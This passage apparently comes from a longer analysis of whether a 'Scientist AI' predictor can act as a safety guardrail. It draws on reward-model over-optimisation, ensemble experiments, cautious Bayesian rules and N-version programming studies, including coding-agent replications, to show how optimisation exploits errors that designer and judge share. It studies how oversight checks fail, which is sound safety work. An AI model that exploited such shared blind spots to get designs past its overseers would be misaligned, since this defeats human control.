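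Marklund and colleagues' main proof assumes that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. An extended version allows perfect generalisation within groups of outcomes but none between groups. Real models probably generalise in ways that neither version covers. Marklund and colleagues doubt that this would remove the danger, but they leave fuller analysis to later work. The theorem therefore shows that strong optimisation can turn a useful score into a dangerous one, but not how likely this is for a particular predictor.

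### Ensembles of reward models

One possible remedy is to average the scores of several models (an ensemble). If five models with independent errors rated the 100 candidates, the winner's expected error would fall from 1.77 to 0.46 and its expected safety would rise from 1.77 to 2.29. But if the errors of each pair of models had a correlation of 0.5, the expected error would be 1.19, and adding more models could not reduce it below about 1.02.

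Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested how much real reward models share errors. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which determined the starting parameters and the sample of training text. They then fine-tuned each model five times for each task, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. These 25 were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data, but they differed much more on answers that one of them had selected.

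In a summarisation task, one of the largest models picked the best of 64 summaries, and others then rated its choice. Summaries picked at random had an average rating of 0.67.

| Model that rates the chosen summary | Average rating |
|---|---:|
| The model that chose it | 2.88 |
| A model with the same pretraining | 2.63 |
| A model with different pretraining | 2.35 |

This is close to the best-of-100 test with real judges. The rating dropped by 0.25 when the second judge had the same pretraining as the first and by 0.53 when it didn't, so shared pretraining hid more than half of the overrating that the judge with different pretraining exposed. The true overrating may be larger than 0.53, because all the models learned from the same human preferences.

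Ensembles did help. In the same task, a still larger reward model scored summaries chosen by a single large model above those of the unoptimised system 85.3 percent of the time. An ensemble of five models with the same pretraining raised this to 87.3 percent, and an ensemble of five differently pretrained models raised it to 90 percent.

The benefit of an ensemble was clearer under stronger optimisation. In a dialogue task with the smallest models, Eisenstein and colleagues halved the penalty for moving away from the original chatbot. The evaluator's score then fell from 1.03 to −0.35 when a single reward model guided the training, but only from 1.75 to 1.22 when an ensemble of differently pretrained models did.

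But the ensembles failed when every member made the same mistake. About 8 percent of the dialogue answers in the preference data were lists, but after training against an ensemble, roughly half of the model's answers were. Summaries doubled in length when the model was trained for quality, and became short and left out numbers when it was trained for factual accuracy. Every member of the ensemble rewarded these changes, so the errors did not show up as disagreement between members. Eisenstein and colleagues were therefore less optimistic than Thomas Coste and colleagues, who had argued in 2023, based on experiments with synthetic labels, that ensembles effectively mitigate the problem.

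When Eisenstein and colleagues replaced the larger reward model they had used as an evaluator with a language model that had not seen the preference data, they found more cases in which further optimisation made the answers worse. The larger reward model had learned from the same preferences as the models it was checking, so it probably shared some of their errors.

Researchers have since looked for ensembles that need less computing power. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews several, including one that puts many output heads on a single shared network. The heads would inherit any error in that network, so such an ensemble may offer little protection against errors that all its members share.

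### Selection without a searching predictor

Choosing designs by a predictor's scores can exploit its errors even if the predictor only answers questions, does no searching, and has no goals or preferences among designs. In best-of-n sampling, a separate model writes the answers, the reward model scores them, and a simple rule keeps the one with the highest score. Gao and colleagues found over-optimisation there too. Engineers who ask a predictor to rate 100 designs and build the winner are doing the same thing.

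The selection may also be hard to notice. Engineers might revise a design 30 times and stop when the predicted risk looks acceptable, without thinking of the 30 earlier versions as rejected candidates. If they also keep revising and resubmitting the design until it passes an independent judge's review, they start to select for that judge's errors as well. An agent built from the predictor could make thousands of such comparisons a day in its code.

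People do control the amount of selection, as the objection says. If engineers compare only two designs, the winner's expected error is 0.40 instead of 1.77. They could also use the score as a pass mark and choose at random among the designs that pass. Suppose again that the model badly overrates 1 percent of designs, and that a quarter of all designs pass, including all the overrated ones. A random choice among those that pass has a 4 percent chance of being an overrated design, compared with 63 percent for the best of 100. The company would give up some expected performance, and its risk would still be higher than if it had picked a design without the model, because the overrated designs always pass.

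## Whether averaging over many theories exposes the error

Choosing a design by its predicted safety is most dangerous when the predictor badly underestimates a risk. Scientist AI protects against this mainly by keeping every plausible theory instead of only the best one, so a design that looks safe under one theory may look dangerous under another. Bengio's *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds* treats admitting any hypothesis that the data do not contradict as central to the scientific method.

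Bengio and colleagues point out in the 2025 proposal that if two theories explain the data equally well and only one predicts harm, a network trained in the ordinary way may settle on either. Averaging over both theories keeps the prediction of harm, which ordinary training can lose.

### Three theories and a 1 percent limit

Suppose a company installs an agent only if the predictor puts the risk of serious harm at 1 percent or less. Three theories fit the evidence. Theory A has a weight of 0.70 and puts the risk at 0.1 percent. Theory B has a weight of 0.28 and puts it at 0.2 percent. Theory C has a weight of only 0.02, but puts it at 90 percent. The average is:

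0.70 × 0.001 + 0.28 × 0.002 + 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.019

The predictor reports a risk of 1.9 percent, and the company blocks the design. Theory C contributes more than nine-tenths of that figure. A predictor that kept only theory A would have reported 0.1 percent, so averaging has prevented a false approval.

Now suppose the search for theories never found C. The weights of A and B rise to about 0.71 and 0.29, and the average falls to 0.13 percent. The higher of the two risk estimates is only 0.2 percent, so the design passes. Both theories omit whatever makes the design dangerous, though engineers might be reassured that the system used two.

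### The guarantee for a cautious rule

An average can still dilute a correct warning. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) looked for a rule that, with high probability, would never underestimate the true risk. They imagine a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the data. One member has the correct theory, but nobody knows which one. A majority vote could overrule that member. But the committee's highest estimate of harm can't be lower than the correct member's, so anyone who acts on the highest estimate won't underestimate the risk.

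Real theories differ in plausibility, so the rule has to ignore the far-fetched ones. The first version multiplies each theory's weight by its estimate of harm, then uses the estimate from the theory with the largest product. If the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution, the true theory's weight approaches 1 as data accumulate. With enough data, the rule's estimate is therefore at least as high as the true risk, but the theorem does not specify how much data this requires.

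The second version drops the assumption of independence, which rarely holds for an agent whose actions affect what it observes next. It ranks the theories from heaviest to lightest and keeps a theory if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that theory and all heavier ones. It then uses the highest estimate of harm among the theories it kept. If α is smaller than δ times the true theory's prior weight, then with probability at least 1 − δ this estimate never falls below the true risk. The proof relies on the fact that the true theory's weight has at most a δ chance of ever falling below δ times its prior weight.

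For the three theories, the rules give these estimates:

| Rule | Risk if the search found C | Risk if it did not |
|---|---:|---:|
| Weighted average | 1.9% | 0.13% |
| Theory with the largest weight × harm | 90% | 0.1% |
| Highest estimate, α = 0.1 | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Highest estimate, α = 0.01 | 90% | 0.2% |

With α at 0.1, the supposedly cautious rule discards theory C and approves a design that averaging would block. It keeps C only if α is 0.02 or lower. For a 95 percent guarantee, α must be less than a twentieth of the true theory's prior weight, and nobody knows that weight. If the search never found C, every rule approves the design.

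Both guarantees assume that the true theory is in the set and has a prior weight above zero. Bengio and colleagues state this assumption, and in their committee analogy one member is likewise known to be right.

They tested the rules in a simulated game with ten possible actions, each with ten yes-or-no features. A hidden list determined which features earned a reward, and the game ended in an explosion if a reward exceeded a threshold, so the actions with the highest rewards were also the riskiest. Over 10,000 games, when α was very low, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions but little reward. When α was near 1, the guardrail rejected few actions and explosions were frequent. The weighted average prevented explosions when the limit on risk was strict but allowed many when it was loose.

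The agent started each game by giving equal weight to all 1,024 possible lists, so the true theory was always in the set. The experiment therefore measures how much caution reduces the agent's performance, but it can't show what happens when the true theory is missing.

### A hazard with too little weight

Finding the dangerous theory may not be enough. Suppose two theories differ only in that the second adds a mechanism by which thousands of batteries disturb the grid. If all the data come from single batteries, both theories fit them equally well, and the ratio of their weights stays at its prior value. Bengio and colleagues describe the same problem with a theory that predicts actual harm and one that predicts recorded harm, which the data can't distinguish as long as the records are accurate.

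Because the prior penalises length, a theory that needs ten extra bits for the battery mechanism has only 1/1,024 of the shorter theory's weight. Even if its risk estimate is 90 percent, it adds less than 0.1 percentage points to the average. If the shorter theory's estimate is 0.1 percent, seven extra bits, about one typed character, are enough to keep the average under the 1 percent limit, so the design is approved.

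A cautious rule with α set to 0.0005 would keep the ten-bit addition and block the design. But ten bits can encode 1,024 additions, and some might predict disaster from harmless designs, which the rule could then block too. Bengio and colleagues list this overcaution first among their open problems and suggest that a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour might help limit it.

A preference for short theories can also help safety. A theory based on the general physics of power grids explains existing records of generators, motors and storms, and it may also imply trouble from synchronised batteries without being any longer. If so, a theory would need extra bits to leave that interaction out. Bengio and colleagues build a similar idea into the 2026 design by requiring future events to follow the same causal mechanisms as past ones. This should help most with hazards that follow from familiar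 mechanisms, and least with those whose mechanisms have left no trace in the data.

The computation needed to simulate a theory could make averaging less likely to expose the error. In the 2025 proposal, the neural network has to estimate how well each theory fits the data, and it will tend to underrate theories that take more computation to simulate. Bengio and colleagues count this as a safety advantage, because a theory that contained a hidden scheming agent would need extra computation. But a theory in which 50,000 batteries react to one another also needs more computation than one in which each battery faces a fixed grid, so the network could underrate the theory that predicts this hazard as well.

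### When every theory is wrong

Statisticians call a set of theories misspecified if none of them is true. With independent observations, the posterior then concentrates on the theories with the lowest relative entropy to the truth, as Bengio and colleagues note. Relative entropy measures how much worse a theory predicts the data, on average, than the truth would. It doesn't measure how much harm each mistake could cause.

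Suppose that electricity demand rises on half of all days, and that synchronised batteries cut the power on one day in 10,000. The first theory is right about demand but predicts a power cut on only one day in a million. The second is right about power cuts but predicts that demand rises on 45 percent of days. Their relative entropies are about 0.0004 and 0.0050 per day, so the posterior will typically favour the first theory by about 100 to 1 after 1,000 days and about 11,000 to 1 after 2,000. More data therefore makes the estimate of the danger worse, because the second theory loses far more weight for its small daily error than the first does for its hundredfold error about a rare disaster.

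A heavy weight also doesn't show that a theory is true. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin 1,000 times, and the only two theories available give heads a 40 percent chance and a 60 percent chance. The two are equally wrong, but there is about an even chance that the posterior will favour one of them by more than 5,000 to 1, purely through luck. The averaged prediction is then almost the same as the leading theory's.

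A direct comparison with the data would expose this error. The 60 percent theory predicts about 600 heads in 1,000 tosses, and a fair coin gives about 500, a gap of more than six standard deviations. Engineers could test a predictor's theories the same way, by simulating data from them and comparing the results with the real record. But this reveals only errors that affect the data they have. If the record contains no large fleets of batteries, theories that omit how the batteries in such fleets interact can match it perfectly.

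Even when the true theory is included, the 2024 guarantees apply only to sets of theories that can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. For larger sets, Bengio and colleagues describe the question of when the posterior finds the truth as delicate. The 2025 proposal also leaves open whether Bayesian methods are neutral enough about the choice of theories.

### What the other safeguards can reveal

Bengio and colleagues plan to include all existing human theories, which guards only against overlooking theories that scientists have already proposed. In the three-theory example, C would be included if an engineer had published it, but it would still need enough weight to affect the decision.

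They propose confidence intervals for a different problem, in which the system has found roughly the right theory but has some details wrong or approximates its predictions poorly. Suppose the network estimates a risk of 0.8 percent, with an interval from 0.3 to 2 percent. A cautious company would block the design because the upper end exceeds its limit. But if theory C is missing, the network might estimate 0.13 percent, with an interval from 0.10 to 0.17 percent. That interval could accurately describe the network's error in averaging A and B, and further training would narrow it around the wrong risk.

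Written explanations could reveal more. In the 2026 design, a component called the Explainer can propose a small set of statements relevant to a question. The predictor estimates whether they are true, averages over several such sets, and can return the statements with its answer. An engineer who reads them might notice that none concerns many batteries acting together. The engineer's knowledge comes from outside the model, but this check works only if the engineer already suspects the hazard. The Explainer can also add an error of its own by leaving out an interaction that the predictor could have identified.

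A second instance of Scientist AI can catch harm that the first was never asked about, but not a hazard missing from the theories they share. A second network, trained separately towards the same posterior, could also reveal some mistakes. Each question has only one correct answer under that posterior, so if the networks disagree, at least one is wrong. Even when they agree, the posterior itself may be wrong. The safety theorem in the 2026 paper covers a single predictor, and Bengio and colleagues leave open whether its guarantee holds when several predictors interact.

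### The defenders' answers

The 2026 paper requires the set of theories to contain at least one correct causal model. Bengio and colleagues defend this requirement by pointing out that theories can use ordinary language, mathematics and computer code of any length, which together can express every known scientific model, and that every theory starts with a weight above zero. This is a good answer to the worry that the system cannot describe a hazard. The ideal posterior therefore always includes theory C, so a false approval must come from a network that failed to find C or from a posterior that gave it too little weight.

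They propose to solve the first problem with more computing power. They call a predictor epistemically cautious if it is rarely confident where the ideal posterior is not. At one setting of their definition, a predictor fails on a question if its risk estimate is below 0.5 percent when the posterior's is above 1 percent. The predictor that missed theory C fails because it reported 0.13 percent instead of 1.9 percent. They prove that the share of such failures shrinks towards zero with training. But the proof assumes that the network's answers converge on the posterior for almost all questions, and a search that keeps missing an important theory would violate that assumption.

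Even a small share of failures matters when people choose among designs, because picking the design with the lowest predicted risk favours falsely confident answers. Bengio and colleagues accept that rare overconfident answers may remain after any finite amount of training. They compare these answers to established scientific theories that fail when experiments reach untested conditions.

More computation doesn't solve the second problem, because it only brings the network closer to a posterior that assigns the hazard too low a probability. Better data could solve it, and the 2026 paper assumes that a growing dataset eventually reveals as much about the true causal model as observable facts can. For a new kind of agent, however, the decisive observations might come only after people have deployed it. Part of the paper's safety argument also assumes that the guardrail would be adequate if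 it used the ideal posterior, which is false in the battery case.

In the 2024 paper, Bengio and colleagues also suggest deriving guarantees from partial explanations, much as people tell cautious stories about what could go wrong. They hope this would remove the need for one theory that is right about everything. A theory that was right about batteries but wrong about daily demand could then still count as a warning. They leave the necessary mathematics to future work.

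Other supporters expect the predictor to provide only part of the assurance. *AI Safety* (2026) treats Scientist AI as one part of a wider system that also includes independent verification and operational controls. In its example, an agent proposes a software patch, and a separate layer compares the predictor's estimates with fixed safety limits before allowing the change. If the predictor has missed a hazard, that comparison will miss it too, so catching the error would depend on the independent verification.

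## Experiments with separately written programs

Independent verification fails when the verifier misses the same hazard as the predictor. Nobody has measured how often this happens with theories of safety, but software engineers have measured how often separately written programs fail together. They run the programs on the same inputs and compare the number of joint failures with the number expected if the programs failed independently. In 2026, two research groups did the same with AI-written programs.

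### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

Knight and Leveson reported the best-known of these experiments in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They gave the same specification to 27 students, 9 at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, and told them not to discuss the project with one another.

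The task, which originally came from an aerospace company, was to write a simplified anti-missile system. Each program received up to 100 simulated radar echoes as points on a plane. It checked 15 geometric conditions, such as whether certain points would fit inside a circle of a given radius, and combined the answers into a decision on whether to launch an interceptor. It had to output this decision and 240 intermediate results. Knight and Leveson counted a failure whenever any of the 241 values was wrong or the program crashed.

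An earlier project had used the same problem and exposed ambiguities in the specification, which Knight and Leveson corrected. They gave each student 15 worked examples for debugging. Each finished program had to pass 200 random test cases, with a different set for each program so that a single test set would not remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson ran the 27 accepted programs on one million random inputs and compared the results with those of a "gold" program that had already been tested on several million cases. They estimated that the million inputs represented about 20 years of use, because most radar scans repeat the previous one and something unusual might happen every ten minutes.

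The programs were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and each of the other 21 was right on more than 99 percent of the inputs. On average, a program failed on about 700 of the million inputs.

Two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. *Reliability via N-version programming*, a 2026 blog post that reworks the figures, gives 127 as the number expected if the programs failed independently. The observed count was about 100 standard deviations above that prediction (z = 100.51), and a z-score of 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99 percent confidence level. Three or more programs failed together on 704 inputs, although the individual failure rates predict less than one such case. Eight programs failed together on two inputs.

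Some pairs were much worse than average. Program 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 inputs, and program 20, from Irvine, failed on every one of them. Program 20 was right on 99.9 percent of all inputs, so it would have looked like an excellent check on program 8. If D is a failure of program 8 and J is a failure of program 20, P(J) was about 0.0009 and P(J | D) was 1. Program 24, also from Irvine, failed on 260 inputs, but never on the same one as any program from Virginia. A buyer could not have told from the programs' individual failure rates which of these two checkers to choose.

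The students' backgrounds didn't explain the overlap. In a preliminary analysis, every common fault turned up at both universities. The most experienced real-time programmer, who had worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory and Oak Ridge, wrote a program that shared several faults with others. When Knight and Leveson asked the students which parts of the problem had given them the most trouble, the answers were surprisingly similar. This fits Eckhardt and Lee's idea that some inputs are harder for everyone.

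### Cosines and straight lines

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults in the programs. They described two of the shared faults in detail, and both came from gaps in the programmers' knowledge of mathematics.

Four student programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are equivalent with unlimited precision, but the students had to use a function that compared numbers with limited precision, and the cosine hardly changes near 0 and 180 degrees. For example, 179.99 and 180 degrees are clearly different angles, but their cosines, −0.99999998 and −1, are equal when rounded to seven decimal places. This fault caused between 71 and 206 failures in each of the four programs, but it made more than one program fail on the same input only eight times. Programs with the same fault can therefore fail on mostly different inputs.

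The other fault concerned three points on a straight line. A program can test for this by measuring the angle at one of the points, which is 180 degrees if that point lies between the other two and zero if it lies at one end. More than one programmer forgot one of these cases. The omission caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program failed every time the second did.

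The faults that Knight and Leveson described as uncorrelated were more like slips. One programmer forgot to assign a value on one path through a function, which caused 607 failures. Another typed y[i] where the calculation needed y[j], which caused 1,297. Either programmer would probably have recognised the mistake on rereading the code. But a programmer who believes that comparing cosines is the same as comparing angles can reread the code repeatedly and find nothing wrong. Similarly, a predictor with a blind spot can recalculate its answer and get the same number.

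Knight and Leveson later wrote that many joint failures came from faults that looked unrelated, sometimes in entirely different parts of the programs. They were puzzled by this until they examined what each program computed along the path that a given input took through it. They developed the explanation with Susan Brilliant in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*.

### Shared faults and testing

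About half of the faults that Knight and Leveson found involved two or more programs. They considered that surprisingly high and offered several possible reasons. Some parts of any problem may be harder, so different people make the same mistakes there. Programmers may also make many unique mistakes, but compilers and tests catch more of those, so the shared ones are left.

If the second explanation is right, testing raises β, the fraction of failures with a shared cause, as Littlewood warned. An experiment with three reactor protection programs, reported by Bishop, gives some support for this. It uncovered 104 faults, 12 of which came from the specification. Acceptance testing removed 84 of the other 92 faults but only 2 of these 12, so the specification's share rose from about 12 percent to 56 percent, or 10 of the 18 faults left. Not every specification fault appears in more than one program,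 and 18 faults are few, but Bishop identifies the specification as the major cause of common faults in the early experiments.

### The critics' objections

Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), who had helped invent N-version programming, criticised the experiment, as did his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph. Nearly five years after the first results appeared, Knight and Leveson answered these critics point by point in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

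The critics argued that the experiment had measured casual classroom programming, because nobody had made the students follow a particular development method and 200 acceptance tests were far too few for critical software. Knight and Leveson replied that the students had tested their own programs first and that the 200 tests were used only to decide which programs to admit to the experiment. As evidence of the programs' quality, they noted that their average program failed on 0.07 percent of inputs, compared with 27 percent in an experiment by Kelly, although they conceded that Kelly may have chosen difficult inputs on purpose.

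Avizienis and Lyu also objected that the task was small and left little room for variety. Their own specification was 64 pages long, while Knight and Leveson's was six. Knight and Leveson replied that theirs was short because it described only what the program should do, whereas the longer one also prescribed many of the algorithms, which made the programs more alike. This answers the complaint about variety well, but it does less to show that the result would hold for large systems. Both sides' programs had at most a couple of thousand lines.

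The most important disagreement was over a later UCLA experiment with six programs in six languages. The UCLA researchers had removed 82 faults before accepting the programs and found only one identical pair among them. They took this as evidence that a more disciplined process prevents common errors. Knight and Leveson objected that independence is a property of failures rather than faults, and that the UCLA group had published no failure rates. They also noted that identical faults made up a much larger share of those found after acceptance. Testing at that stage exposed five faults, two of them identical, although code inspection found six more, all different.

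Kelly suggested that systematic testing would have removed the related faults. Knight and Leveson replied by citing a study of eight programs by Timothy Shimeall and Leveson, in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults behind the correlated failures. Knight and Leveson found this intuitive, because people who write test data may make the same mistakes as the programmers.

Joseph argued that a voting system gives a wrong result only if a majority of its programs make similar errors, so Knight and Leveson should not have counted cases in which the programs failed in different ways. They replied that a system that produces no answer has also failed. That is right for an interceptor, which has to either launch or not. Joseph's distinction is useful in a safety review, which has more time, because if the designer and the judge are both wrong but give different answers, the engineers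 at least learn that something needs investigating.

Bishop also suggests that the launch task may be something of a worst case, which is a reason for caution about the size of the effect. Many parts of the launch program output "true" if any one of several conditions is true, so a mistake in one condition stays hidden until all the others are false. Two programs with unrelated mistakes of this kind will therefore tend to fail on the same inputs. If the other conditions are all false on 1 percent of inputs, this masking alone can make joint failures about 100 times as frequent as they would be if the programs failed independently.

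He also credits the critics' development methods with some success. In a later flight-control experiment that used them, 11 of 12 programs had no known faults after two rounds of acceptance testing. With the versions available after the first round, an average group of three was about 13 times as reliable as a single program. Better methods can reduce the number of shared faults, but it still isn't safe to assume that the remaining faults are independent. Knight and Leveson had claimed only that the independence assumption failed for their particular problem.

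### Whether redundancy still pays

The strongest support for their result came from a NASA experiment whose authors included both Knight and Kelly. Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues published it in 1991 as *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*. Sixty programmers at four universities wrote 20 versions of an aerospace program that detects faulty motion sensors and computes acceleration from the working ones. According to Knight and Leveson's reply, the results again contradicted the assumption that separately written versions fail independently.

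Accounts differ on how much voting helped. The reply, which predates the published paper, lists an average failure rate of 0.6 percent for one program and 0.02 percent for three, a thirtyfold improvement. Bishop, citing a statistically unbiased estimate, reports only a fourfold improvement for an average trio over a single program. The benefit also varied widely among trios. Depending on the operating mode, 60 to 80 percent of trios masked every failure, while about a tenth reduced failures by 20 percent or less.

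Some of the joint failures in the NASA programs came from two quite different faults in the part that decides which sensors to trust. Both tended to cause failures when a sensor's status changed. A designer and a judge could likewise fail together if their theories contained different mistakes that mattered under the same unusual conditions.

Voting would also have made Knight and Leveson's own programs much more reliable. Their counts of joint failures imply that an average trio would fail on about 37 of the million inputs, compared with about 700 for a single program. If the programs had failed independently, the trio would have failed on about 1. An engineer who assumed independence would therefore have underestimated the trio's failure rate by a factor of more than 30, but would still have been right to prefer the trio to one average program.

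Hatton (1997) analysed the same data in *Are N average software versions better than 1 good version*. The abstract, published under the title *N-version Design vs. One Good Version*, concludes that several parallel versions are significantly better than the best single version available at the time, especially when failure is expensive, and that they pay for themselves in the long run. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, agreed that the known experiments show diverse software to be more reliable "on average".

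*N-Version Programming... For the nth Time* (2009), a blog post, describes a 2001 analysis by the computer scientist Lui Sha, who concluded that a team with limited time and money should almost always write one reliable program rather than three that vote. A company with a Scientist AI would face a similar choice between improving its only predictor and paying for a separate judge. The better choice depends on what the extra money buys, since an improved predictor with the same blind spot would still approve the designs it affects.

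Bishop's calculations suggest that using separately written programs helps most when each program is already likely to be free of faults. If each program has a 50 percent chance of being fault-free, a majority of three voting programs is no more likely to be fault-free than a single program. At 90 percent, the risk of not having a fault-free majority is about 3 times lower than the risk that a single program has a fault, and at 99 percent it is about 30 times lower. He concluded that this diversity can't replace careful quality control.

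### Agreement as a test of correctness

In a vote, the system acts on the majority's answer, so two programs with the same error can outvote a correct one. Engineers can also use a second program as a check on the first. They accept the first program's answer if the two answers match and investigate if they don't.

Checking resembles the relation between a designer and a judge more closely than voting does. The recommended design depends on one answer about what is dangerous, the verdict depends on another, and approval means that the two match. A single objection stops the design, so a correct judge cannot be outvoted. But if the designer and judge are wrong in the same way, their agreement looks the same as agreement between two correct programs.

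Knight and Leveson describe engineers who proposed to test critical software by automatically running two separately written programs on huge numbers of inputs and treating every matching output as correct. This would avoid working out the right outputs by hand, which is slow and expensive for complicated inputs. The method made sense only if the programs were very unlikely to contain the same fault. Two earlier experiments had relied on such matches without verifying the outputs independently, so they could have missed errors the programs shared. Running more inputs would not have helped, because whenever both programs gave the same wrong answer, it would have counted as a success.

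A separately written program is nevertheless a good check on most errors. In Knight and Leveson's data, when one program failed, another chosen at random failed on the same input less than 2 percent of the time, so comparing the two would have exposed at least 98 percent of the first program's failures on average. But the failures of programs 8 and 20 overlapped completely, and comparing those two would reveal only the failures in which their wrong answers differed.

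Bishop's review covers several experiments with this method, which engineers call back-to-back testing. In one experiment on nuclear protection programs, the method found 31 of 33 distinct faults. Of the other two, one was a minor inaccuracy within the permitted tolerance and one may not have been a fault. The comparison also revealed a fault shared by programs that the researchers had thought were perfect. An incorrect acceptance test had caused it, so every program that passed the test had the same fault. A predictor that writes the stress tests for its own designs could cause the same problem.

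Back-to-back testing found 18 of 27 faults in the launch programs and 123 of 270 in another set of programs, which was as good as the results of more laborious methods. The detection rates may be lower partly because researchers in these two studies used a majority vote to decide which program was at fault. If two programs shared an error and the third was correct, the researchers identified the correct one as faulty. In the nuclear experiment, any difference led the researchers to examine all three programs. A company that consults a second judge would likewise have to examine both the original predictor and the judge whenever they disagree. If the engineers assume that the predictor is right because it has the better record, they will dismiss the judge's warning in the cases where they need it.

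### Coding agents repeat the experiment

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment from the same specification, using AI coding agents, which cost less than recruiting 27 programmers. Each of 23 language models, running in one of five agent systems such as Claude Code and OpenAI Codex, attempted the program once each in Pascal, Python and Rust, for a total of 69 attempts.

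Forty-eight of the attempts passed the 200-case acceptance test. Most of the rejected attempts produced no usable program, and only four ran and gave a wrong answer. On the million inputs that followed, 27 of the accepted programs never failed, while the worst failed 10,469 times.

Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, nearly four times the roughly 115 expected if failures were independent (z = 29.20). This excess was smaller than the tenfold one among the students' programs, but the failures were much more alike. Of the 210 pairs in which both programs failed at least once, 121 failed on exactly the same inputs, and in 87 of those 121 the two programs came from different agent systems. Changing the programming language didn't help much either. When Ron and colleagues analysed the languages separately, they found 419 joint failures each for Pascal, Python and Rust.

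Most of this overlap came from one mistake in geometry. Two of the 15 conditions ask whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. To answer, a program needs the smallest circle that contains all three. Many of the agents' programs instead computed the circle that passes through all three, which can be much larger. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the smallest containing circle has a radius of 5, and the circle through all three has a radius of 13. If the permitted radius is 6, the points fit, but a program with this mistake reports that they don't.

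Ron and colleagues write that most of the errors came from weaknesses in the specification. That is true of a smaller group of faults, in which an ambiguity about angles interacted with the limited precision of the comparisons. It seems less true of the circle mistake, since the condition was clear and the programs used the wrong geometry. The acceptance test had little chance of catching the circle mistake, because a program with a fault that affects 419 inputs in a million will pass 200 random tests about 92 percent of the time.

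Voting still helped on average. Ron and colleagues formed all 17,296 possible groups of three programs and found that the mean number of failures fell from 387 for one program to 131 for a group. In 68 percent of the groups, the majority was never wrong. They call this the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is useful.

The averages overstate how well voting protected against shared errors. The worst program accounted for more than half of all the individual failures, and the others averaged 173 each. Much of the improvement therefore came from outvoting one unusually bad program. The trios that failed at all averaged about 416 failures, close to the maximum of 419, so voting either removed the common error or left it almost unchanged.

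The published counts imply that 18 of the 48 programs failed on the same 419 inputs. In Eckhardt and Lee's terms, those inputs had a difficulty of 18/48, or 0.375, while most others had a difficulty of zero. If the 18 programs also gave the same wrong answers, it is possible to calculate how often different ways of combining randomly chosen programs would have let the error through:

| How the programs are used | Chance that the shared error gets through |
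|---|---:|
| One program alone | 37.5% |
| One program, checked by a copy of itself | 37.5% |
| Majority vote of three programs | 31.3% |
| Two programs that have to agree | 13.6% |
| Three programs that have to agree | 4.7% |

Requiring agreement is much more effective than voting here, because one correct program is enough to block a wrong answer. But when the programs disagree, the system has no answer, and someone has to find out which program is right. The figures depend on picking the checker at random. If engineers already have a program with the circle mistake, the chance that another program from the set has it too is 17 in 47, or 36 percent.

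Ron and colleagues tested one specification and took one program from each combination of agent system, model and language, so another run would probably give different counts. In summarizing the original experiment, they also mistakenly report that 24 of the 1986 programs failed at least once, but Knight and Leveson's table shows 21.

### Twelve models and 224 problems

A second study, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026), covered a much wider range of tasks. It gave 224 programming-contest problems to 12 language models. Each model wrote five solutions in each of five programming languages under each of three kinds of prompt: a plain instruction, a request for step-by-step reasoning, and a request for an unconventional solution.

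The researchers discarded the 41 percent of solutions that failed a few basic tests. Another language model helped write the remaining test inputs, but the correct outputs came from human-written reference solutions, so an AI model's mistake could not be counted as the correct answer.

They counted a solution, or a group of voting solutions, as reliable on a problem only if it passed every test. They then compared the gain from voting with the gain that independent failures would have allowed. If independence would raise reliability from 88 to 93 percent, for example, and voting raised it only to 90 percent, the group would have captured 40 percent of the possible gain. The results were:

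| Group | Share of the possible gain, three versions | Share of the possible gain, five versions |
|---|---:|---:|
| All groups | 43% | 44% |
| All versions from one model | 27% | 24% |
| Versions from at least two models | 44% | 44% |

Voting raised the average reliability from 88 percent to 90 percent with three versions and 91 percent with five. Mixing models helped most, and each of the 12 models gained more from voting in a mixed group than from voting with other samples of its own work. Mixing programming languages helped less. Changing the prompt made almost no difference, even when it asked for an unconventional solution. The prompt result suggests that a company would gain little by asking the same predictor to act as a sceptical safety inspector.

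Failures were most correlated on inputs near the limits of a problem, such as the largest permitted input. Nogueira and colleagues found that 66 percent of solution pairs failed together significantly more often on ordinary tests than they would if their failures were independent, and 72 percent did on these edge cases. Two solutions by the same model also had more in common on the edge cases. Dangerous situations for an AI agent are likely to be unusual too, so a judge may be less independent in them than it is on routine cases.

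No combination of models beat the best single one. The most reliable pair, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-OSS, reached 97 percent, while GPT-OSS alone reached 98 percent. This agrees with Sha's preference for one good version, at least when the alternative is to let weaker versions vote. A weaker model could still help as a checker, because it can raise a valid objection even if its own solutions are worse.

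The size of the shortfall depends partly on how Nogueira and colleagues defined independence. Their calculation treats all tests of one kind as equally difficult, but some tests are bound to be harder than others, and Eckhardt and Lee showed that this alone makes failures coincide. Nogueira and colleagues reduced this problem by analysing ordinary and edge-case tests separately when they compared pairs. The study left out the largest frontier models. The stronger models it included had less in common with other models, though each model's failures remained highly correlated with one another.

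To find out why the solutions failed, the researchers read about 650 of them from 15 problems. On some problems, the solutions failed in many different ways. One problem asked whether certain values on a grid were connected. The 34 partly correct solutions failed on 16 different combinations of tests, but most of them made the same mistake of relying on overall quantities, such as the grid's dimensions, and ignoring how the values were arranged. An engineer who looked only at the test results could have taken this shared mistake for many unrelated errors.

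## Experiments in which language models judge work

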